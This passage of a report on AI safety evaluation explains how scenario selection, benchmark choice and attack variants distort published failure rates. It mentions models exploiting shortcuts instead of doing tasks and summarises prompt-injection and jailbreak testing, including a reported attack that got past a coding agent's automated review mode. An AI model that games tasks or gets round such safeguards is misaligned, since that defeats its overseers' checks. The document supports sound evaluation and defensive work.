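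Leaving out the reference models also means that people who use those models can't see how they compare with others. Depending on any particular model makes a test hard to extend. *Benchmark Inflation* wrote new questions in the style of TruthfulQA, but had to leave out the filtered part because the version of GPT-3 that had filtered the original questions was no longer available.

When an auditor invents the scenarios, testers can fix the wording in advance. Bloom has a mode that gives every model identical prompts, but only for conversations of one question and one answer. This mode makes the auditor much less useful, because it can't follow up on a suspicious reply. For longer conversations, testers can use the same seeds with more than one auditor, as Petri 2.0 does, and check whether the models rank in the same order. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors in a pilot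 study. Each additional auditor adds a full set of conversations and judgements for every model.

Testing every model on the same scenarios can still favour one model if someone adjusts the selection after seeing the scores. Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that their method for shrinking benchmarks is open to this misuse, because someone could try different distance measures and thresholds until a preferred model comes out ahead. They recommend fixing and publishing all the settings before the evaluation.

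Once every model has run on the same scenarios, testers should compare them scenario by scenario. Much of the error that both models share, because the draw was unusually easy or difficult, then cancels in the difference. The variance of the difference, the square of its standard error, is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 × Cov(*A*, *B*)

where the covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), measures how far the two failure rates rise and fall together from one draw to another. If each model gets its own random draw of scenarios, the covariance is zero.

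Suppose testers draw scenarios at random from a very large pool with the same mix as the example. With one run of each model per scenario, testing A and B on the same scenarios rather than separate draws reduces the variance by 14%, so the testers need 14% fewer scenarios for an equally precise comparison. With ten runs per scenario, the reduction is 46%, because averaging over more runs removes some of the random variation, and differences in difficulty that affect both models then account for more of the variance that remains.

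Pairing takes almost no computation, but testers must keep the result of every run, and outsiders can repeat the calculation only if those results are public. Pairing makes a comparison more precise but not fairer. On the 54 scenarios that A failed, a paired analysis would estimate the 14-point gap between A and B with a smaller standard error, but most of that gap would still come from choosing A as the reference model.

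## Reporting how the scenarios were chosen

A buyer who reads that model A failed a safety test 32% of the time and model B 18% of the time will probably choose B. If the publication adds that the testers built the test from A's failures, the same figures are no longer a reason to choose B. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". To judge such a claim, readers need to know how the set was built.

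Batalis compares AI evaluations to laboratory work. A drug that slows the growth of two lines of lung cancer cells may not work on others, even other lines of lung cancer cells. Biologists can allow for this if a paper names the cell lines. Readers of an AI evaluation need similar information about the scenarios.

### What to disclose

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The source and size of the pool | No selection rule can pick a situation that the pool lacks |
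| The selection rule and its thresholds | The rule decides how much each kind of scenario counts |
| The reference models, with their versions and settings | A test made from one model's failures counts against that model and others like it |
| The number of runs used to choose | With more runs, scenarios that the model rarely fails also qualify |
| Whether the results come from fresh runs | The runs used to choose exaggerate the failure rate |
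| What the testers discarded, and why | Each removal is a further selection |
| The failure rate on a random sample | It shows how far the chosen set differs from ordinary use |

A description such as "every scenario on which model A failed at least once" means little without the number of runs, which is easy to forget. In the example pool, 54 scenarios fit this description after one run each, and 823 fit it after 150 runs each.

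Discarding scenarios can also change the result. Reviewers might remove the 12 ambiguous instructions from the set of 54 because they can't agree on what the model should have done. This is reasonable, but it raises A's expected failure rate from 32% to 38%, since A usually passes those 12.

Discarding runs can have an even larger effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR discounted successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the task. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

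The random sample is often the hardest item to provide, because it requires a record of real use. Evaluators without such a record can still report the failure rate on a random draw from their own pool. For model A, this would be about 5.4%, compared with 32% on the selected set. The comparison shows how much the selection rule raised the rate, but not how often A fails in real use.

### A model disclosure

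All seven items fit into a short paragraph. This one describes the set of 54 scenarios from the example pool:

> The developer of model A wrote the pool of 1,000 scenarios. The testers ran A once on each and kept all 54 that it failed: 8 routine requests, 12 ambiguous instructions, 30 with conflicting goals and 4 with misleading documents. No other model influenced the choice. In ten fresh runs on each of the 54 scenarios, A failed 32% of the time and B 18%. Because A's failures determined the set, these rates do not show which model is safer or how often either fails in use. The testers also made 1,000 random draws from the full pool, in proportion to real use, and ran each model once on each draw. A failed 18 times and B 25 times. All runs used temperature 1 and the same judge.

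Readers can learn from this that A failed on 5.4% of the pool, that many of these failures were partly bad luck, and that over half of them involved conflicting goals. They can also learn that A fails about 1.8% of the time in ordinary use. The two failure rates alone would not show any of this.

The disclosure also lets the buyer see how uncertain the comparison is. On the randomly drawn scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 1.1% to 2.8% for A and 1.7% to 3.7% for B. A gap of seven failures in 1,000 runs could easily be chance, so the buyer still doesn't know which model is safer in use.

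A much shorter report might state only that, on 54 challenging scenarios, A failed 32% of the time and B failed 18% of the time. That would be accurate, but most readers would draw the wrong conclusion.

Some researchers already disclose this kind of information. Palisade published the criteria for its bounty, and Liu and colleagues warned that their three malicious agent skills were not typical.

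### How much evaluators disclose

Many publications leave out simpler facts than the selection rule. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 40 safety benchmarks and five related resources, such as training datasets. Their comparison lacks the number of tasks or the number of tools available to the agent for 26 of the 45 (58%). They take this as a sign that the field has no agreed standard for describing a benchmark. The 58% figure may overstate the problem, because some entries, such as a collection of text-based games, may have no tools to count.

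Readers can't assume that scenarios were randomly sampled if the selection method isn't reported, since fewer than one in five of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling.

Li and colleagues also ran their own experiment, and their report of it shows how much readers can learn from even a brief account of how test cases were chosen. They tested 12 models on four benchmarks, including InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data its tools return. They used 50 of its 1,054 cases: the first 25 in the official test set that involve direct harm and the first 25 that involve stealing data. They used a stronger version of the attacks because the basic version hardly ever succeeded against most of the models and so couldn't be used to rank them.

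Choosing the stronger attacks is a form of selection by vulnerability. The paper gives the reason for this choice, so readers can see that the results don't show how the models handle ordinary attacks. Even the stronger attacks didn't separate the models well, as 10 of the 12 models resisted all 50 attacks.

Taking the first 25 cases of each type is easy to repeat, but it may have produced a narrow set. InjecAgent covers 17 tools that a user might rely on and 62 that an attacker might want the agent to use. Its 1,054 cases equal 17 × 62, so it apparently pairs every user tool with every attacker tool. If the test set lists the cases one user tool at a time, the first 25 of each type could all involve the same user tool. The other 1,004 cases had no chance of selection, so weighting the results can't correct for their absence. A random draw with a published seed, the number that lets others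 reproduce the draw, would have been just as easy to repeat.

### Which benchmarks evaluators report

Evaluators who use published benchmarks also choose which ones to report. In the same experiment, Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, and on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether they break rules to meet targets. It had the best score of the 12 models on AgentDojo, another test of hidden instructions. Someone who published only the AgentDojo result could present Grok 4.20 as the safest of the 12.

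Li and colleagues found that the four benchmarks' rankings of models agreed no more than chance would produce (Kendall's *W* = 0.10). Some disagreement is to be expected, because the benchmarks test different risks and a model can do well on one and badly on another without either result being wrong. InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing to the rankings, because 10 of the 11 models in this calculation scored zero on it. But a reader who sees the results of only one benchmark still needs to know whether the evaluators ran the others.

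Developers have reported results on a small share of the available safety benchmarks. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a count by Röttger and colleagues, who found that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018. As of March 2024, evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them. Kaiyom and colleagues also criticise opaque external tests, such as one for which the UK's AI Safety Institute published results for five models without naming them. These observations are more than two years old, and many evaluators have since begun to publish more.

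### Statements in system cards

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra contain some of the clearest statements about how test scenarios were chosen. They explain that earlier models' weaknesses shaped the harassment and jailbreak tests, so readers won't mistake the harassment result for a failure rate in actual use or treat all of Astra's lead on the jailbreak prompts as progress.

Anthropic's summaries describe its tests in more general terms. The abstract of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) mentions "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of the model's safeguards. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to a "standard set of safety evaluations", on which Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5.

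A summary has little room for methods, but readers need to know what "higher difficulty" means to interpret a comparison. If testers make a set harder by collecting an older model's failures, the newer model will look better than it is. Writing more demanding requests without looking at any model's results avoids this bias. A standard set keeps difficulty constant between releases, but it has the same bias if its designers started from an older model's failures.

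### What the guidance asks for

Official and company guidance recommends that evaluators describe their scenarios, but it rarely recommends that they report the rule used to select them. Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) wrote the post *What information should AI evaluators share?* for an international network of government bodies that test AI. The post recommends describing a dataset in as much detail as is safe, including its tasks, languages and creation date, and whether any answers depend on time or place. For example, the answer to a question about Canada's current prime minister changes over time. The post also recommends explaining whether the test represents typical users, experts or people with malicious aims.

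ISED asks evaluators to explain how they created and validated a dataset only when they keep its contents secret. But it also aims to let readers judge whether the "dataset curation" suits the purpose, which suggests that evaluators should explain their choices for public sets too. Publishing the scenarios alone would not let readers judge this. Someone could read all 54 scenarios in the example set without realising that they are one model's failures, because the other 946 are missing.

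In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators for enough detail about "the tasks or task distribution" to show which skills, behaviours or failures the evaluation tests, but not for how they chose the tasks. Of the claims the playbook covers, this omission matters less for claims that a model is capable of something, because a few well-documented successes can support them, and more for comparisons between models. OpenAI recommends giving both models the same tasks, but the comparison is still unfair if evaluators drew those tasks from one model's failures. The playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or a model's propensity to misbehave, where failure rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios.

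Li and colleagues propose a minimum reporting standard with eight items:

- the threat model and the agent's authority
- how realistic the environment is
- a joint measure of safety and usefulness
- how often the model refuses harmless tasks
- harm scores weighted by severity
- variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how the evaluators checked any model they used as a judge
- the correlation with tests of general capability

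None of these items concerns how the evaluators chose the scenarios, so a benchmark could meet the whole standard even if it consisted entirely of scenarios that one model had failed.

| What to disclose | ISED | OpenAI | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scenarios contain | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| How evaluators created the set | For secret sets | No | No |
| Selection rule and thresholds | No | No | No |
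| Reference models | No | No | No |
| Whether results come from fresh runs | No | No | No |
| Which results evaluators disqualified | No | Yes | No |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | No | Yes |

A confidence interval can't replace information about how the scenarios were chosen. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%. ISED explains this as the range to expect if evaluators repeated the test with different but similar questions. That interpretation works if the 100 questions resemble a random draw from a larger population, but not if the evaluators chose them for their difficulty.

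In the model disclosure, ten fresh runs of each scenario give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 35% for model A's failure rate. The interval is fairly narrow but far above A's 1.8% failure rate in use, because it reflects only the randomness of A's answers on these 54 scenarios. If the disclosure omitted the selection rule, a reader could mistake the narrow interval for evidence that the estimate applies beyond these scenarios.

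Some guidance deals with narrower questions. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers seeking grants to study how AI affects its users, Anthropic asks for a precise definition of a pass and a fail, and recommends measuring both harm and excessive refusal. Measuring both would help reveal a one-sided choice of scenarios, since a model that refuses everything could pass a test made up only of harmful requests.

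### Reasons for keeping scenarios secret

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish every scenario, including the risk of misuse. ISED points out that a test on weapons or cyberattacks may need detailed questions and answers about how to carry out attacks, and that publishing a complete jailbreak test would give attackers step-by-step instructions.

Another reason is that developers may train their models on a published test, even by accident. A good score then no longer shows how the model handles new situations. Holding back a few scenarios does little to prevent this, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data. ISED concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the scenarios to reduce this risk substantially, though they still disagree about how much.

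AI companies also have commercial secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive.

These reasons rarely justify withholding the selection rule. The model disclosure contains no scenario text, so it gives attackers no prompts to copy and developers no test questions to train on. ISED recommends a similar compromise for sensitive datasets, in which evaluators explain how they created and validated the set and provide metadata and possibly synthetic examples.

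Sometimes even the counts and rules are too sensitive to publish. The model disclosure shows that conflicting goals account for 30 of A's 54 failures. In a test about weapons, attackers could use the same kind of breakdown to find where a model's safeguards are weakest. A rule such as "every request that succeeded when the attacker split it across five messages" would reveal the attack. In these cases, evaluators can publish the total number of scenarios and a more general version of the rule, and give the details to the developer or a government institute. ISED likewise distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted institutions and developers.

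A developer that knows the rule could also train its model on new scenarios built the same way. This is harder than training on the test, and it may make the model safer if the new scenarios are varied enough. But it can raise the score more than it improves behaviour elsewhere, so evaluators may want to publish the rule only after testing.

Synthetic examples raise their own selection problem, because an evaluator who writes three striking ones can make a test look more alarming than it is. A fairer method is to draw a few real scenarios at random and write a harmless equivalent of each. For tests of agents, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly proposes that evaluators share data on a representative subset of tasks and keep a separate set secret for testing.

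Sharing data can also reveal choices that evaluators didn't think to mention. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, with internet access. It learned only from transcripts published by others that they had run the same benchmark without internet access. The scenarios were the same, but the difference in access affected what agents could look up during the test.

### Relying on outside evaluators

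If the scenarios are secret, readers can't check whether the evaluators followed their own rule for choosing them. Outside evaluators with access to the scenarios could check on readers' behalf. Anthropic says it gives independent evaluators deep access to information it can't publish and has them share their evidence and conclusions.

Readers need to know what the evaluators saw and who controlled publication. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR discloses both. The reviewers state that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. They add that the review contains no redactions, and that they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without changing any conclusions.

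Evaluators could publish a similar statement about a secret set of scenarios, such as "The developer had the right to remove scenarios from this test and removed none." If the developer did remove some, the statement should include how many, why, and the failure rate with and without the removed scenarios.

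## Checking how far a published result depends on its scenarios

Readers who have the result for every scenario can recalculate a published failure rate under other assumptions. Most of the checks below take a few minutes in a spreadsheet and don't require access to the model.

### A sequence of checks

| Check | What it reveals | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one category at a time | Whether a single category carries the result | Scenarios and failures in each category |
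| Weight all categories equally | Whether the result depends on the size of the categories | The failure rate in each category |
| Weight categories by use | Whether the result would hold for ordinary users | The same rates, and each category's share of use |
| Compare with a random sample | How far the selection rule moved the rate | Results on a random draw from the same pool |
| Resample the scenarios | How much the rate might change with other scenarios of the same sort | The results for every scenario |
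| Repeat these checks for every model | Whether the ranking survives | The results for every scenario and every model |

Suppose a reader has the results for the 54 scenarios that model A failed, but doesn't know that A's failures determined the set. The first two checks and the weighting by use give these failure rates:

| Scenarios counted | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B | Better model |
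|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 32% | 18% | B |
| Without routine requests | 37% | 21% | B |
| Without ambiguous instructions | 38% | 20% | B |
| Without conflicting goals | 9% | 16% | A |
| Without misleading documents | 33% | 15% | B |
| All categories weighted equally | 20% | 23% | A |
| Categories weighted by use | 1.8% | 2.5% | A |

B's lead comes entirely from the 30 scenarios with conflicting goals, so the result supports only the claim that B handles conflicting goals better. A buyer whose staff often give instructions with conflicting goals may still prefer B.

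Weighting works perfectly in this example only because all scenarios of one type are equally hard. In a real test made from failures, the selected routine requests are probably harder than other routine requests. Reweighting whole categories doesn't correct for that, so the weighted rate will still be too high.

A random sample from the pool shows how large this remaining problem is, especially if the reader compares failure rates within each category. A small sample can be enough when the selection had a strong effect. In one run of 54 randomly drawn scenarios, A would fail about three times, compared with 17 times on the selected set.

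To get an error bar, readers should resample scenarios rather than individual runs. They draw 54 scenarios at random with replacement, include all ten fresh runs each time a scenario is drawn, and calculate the failure rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval.

For model A, resampling the scenarios gives an interval of about 25% to 38%, while the interval that reflects only the randomness of A's answers is 28% to 35%. More runs would shrink the second interval almost to nothing, but the first would never be narrower than about 26% to 37%, because 54 scenarios are a limited sample of situations.

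If each card also lists B's results, the reader can count how often B stays ahead. B leads in more than 99.9% of the draws, even though its lead disappears when the scenarios with conflicting goals are removed. Resampling can't detect bias in how the scenarios were selected, because every new set comes from the same 54 scenarios. A ranking should therefore also hold when categories are removed or reweighted before a reader relies on it for general use.

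Agreement between several benchmarks may support a result less than it seems to. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) warns that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and are highly correlated. Its method estimates how difficult each item is and how well it separates models. A post of the same name about the work reports that a small fraction of the items, selected as the most informative, can recover the benchmarks' scores and rankings. The number of items is therefore a poor guide to how much independent evidence supports a ranking.

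### How a few scenarios can carry a result

Checking a result by removing whole categories of scenarios can miss a handful of scenarios that produce most of the failures. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on them. Without supporting material, the models chose one of these answers 12.0% of the time on average.

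About 46% of the high-risk errors (roughly 374 of 816) came from just 15 questions, which make up 7.5% of the test. If all the questions had been equally risky and the models had erred independently, the worst 15 would have contained about 15% of the errors. All 34 models got the same two questions wrong, with 33 models choosing a high-risk option on one and 27 on the other.

Without the 15 questions, the rate of high-risk errors would fall from 12.0% to about 7.0%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the share of such questions in the test. It would be about 7.7% if they made up 1% of the questions instead of 7.5%, and about 20% if they made up 20%. The 7.0% figure isn't a better estimate, since removing the worst questions after seeing the results lowers any failure rate.

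Running the same questions again would not have revealed this. Wind and colleagues measured how consistently a model chose the same option over repeated runs, on a scale where 100% means every time. The average was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors, so most of these errors would have recurred.

Their error bar for accuracy is about as wide as it should be for 200 questions. The models answered 73.5% correctly on average, with a 95% interval of 67.7% to 79.2%. Treating all 6,800 answers as independent would have given an interval of only about one percentage point either side.

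When every model gets a question wrong, readers should check the answer key before concluding that the models share a knowledge gap. The question format also matters because, as Batalis points out, picking the capital of Laos from four options is different evidence from naming it unaided. Wind and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to free-text answers.

### Reporting a distribution instead of one figure

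Testers can also make a result look more typical than it is by publishing only the most successful version of a test. The success of many jailbreak attacks depends heavily on settings such as the prompt template or the number of rounds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes publishing the success rate of every variant of an attack, along with two summary measures.

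The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the best and the mean success rate, divided by the best:

VSM = (best − mean) ÷ best

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many variants works. Union Coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeds.

Suppose testers try three variants of an attack, P, Q and R, on ten prompts. A tick marks a success.

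| Variant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 60% |
| Q | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | 30% |
| R | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | 30% |
| At least one | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 90% |

The best rate is 60% and the mean is 40%, so VSM is (60 − 40) ÷ 60 = 0.33. Union Coverage is 90%. A paper that reported only P's 60% would overstate how well a typical variant works and understate what an attacker could achieve by trying all three.

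The two measures can change separately. If Q and R had succeeded only on prompts 1, 2 and 3, VSM would still be 0.33, but Union Coverage would be 60%, because Q and R would add no prompts to those P succeeded on.

Maple and colleagues tested two attacks on 100 harmful requests. Against the model Mistral-7B, they tried nine settings of the first attack. The best setting succeeded on 69% of the requests and the mean was 39.7%, for a VSM of 0.425. Union Coverage, the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded, was 88%. They tried 36 settings of the second attack. The best succeeded on 81% of the requests and the mean was 15.9%, for a VSM of 0.80. Union Coverage was 100%.

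Both measures depend on which variants the testers include. Fifteen of the 36 settings never succeeded, and leaving them out would lower VSM from 0.80 to about 0.66. Union Coverage can only rise as testers add variants, and some of the rise comes from the extra attempts, not from differences between the variants. Testers can separate the two effects by running the best variant as many times as there are variants and comparing its combined coverage with Union Coverage.

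### What 0.00% over 72 scenarios supports

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well Claude Code, the company's coding agent, resists prompt injection, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. In auto mode, an automated check, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or either of the other two Claude models tested in auto mode.

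Less than three weeks after the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded 60–80% of the time in a small sample. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026) gives the counts for different versions of the attack as three out of five, three out of five and four out of five.

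These results are consistent, because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs had withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't tune its defences to them. The 0.00% result is therefore good evidence that Opus 5 in auto mode resists these particular attacks. But the attacks in the commissioned test had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is much weaker evidence that Opus 5 would resist an attack developed against it.

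Rehberger's result, like the winning entries in Palisade's bounty, shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Even for this one attack, three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The commissioned test also provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. With auto mode and its safeguards switched off, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there was almost no room for improvement.

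Results differed on other sets of attacks. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 0% for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, but 2.0% after 15 attempts in a general prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic also reports in its announcement that auto mode's classifier, even after improvements, missed 7% of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic warns against reading that 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, and the same caution applies to the 0.00%.

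### The bound that 72 scenarios allow

Suppose Trajectory Labs had drawn its 72 scenarios at random from a large population of possible attacks. Call a scenario "failing" if the attack would succeed at least once in ten runs, and let *f* be the share of failing scenarios in the population. The chance that 72 random draws include none of them is (1 − *f*)⁷². The upper 95% bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

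*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%

So even with random sampling, about one in 25 scenarios could be failing. Putting 720 into the formula instead of 72 would lower the bound to 0.42%, but that would require 720 different scenarios.

To see why the extra runs don't help, suppose an attack always succeeds on 4% of the scenarios in the population and never on the rest. A random sample of 72 scenarios has about a 5% chance of including none where the attack succeeds. In that case the system passes all 720 runs, and it would still pass every run if the same scenarios were run 72,000 times in total.

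We do learn more about the 72 scenarios themselves from the repeated runs. If the runs are independent, the average success rate on these scenarios is probably below 0.42%. For any one scenario, though, the upper bound on the success rate after ten passes is about 26%.

The 4.1% bound is optimistic because it assumes that Trajectory Labs drew the scenarios at random, which Anthropic doesn't state, and that the scenarios are independent of one another. If the 72 scenarios were six versions each of 12 basic attacks, and all versions of an attack gave the same result, the bound would be about 22%. Real attackers also look for attacks that work rather than choosing them at random.

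The same problem affects the comparison with a competitor. In Trajectory Labs' test, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with its own automatic review. If those successes were spread over dozens of scenarios, they are strong evidence that Claude Code did better on this kind of attack. But they could have come from as few as five. If the two products were equally vulnerable, five scenarios in which their results differed would all favour the same product about 6% of the time. A reader would need the results for each scenario to know whether the successes came from many scenarios or only a few.
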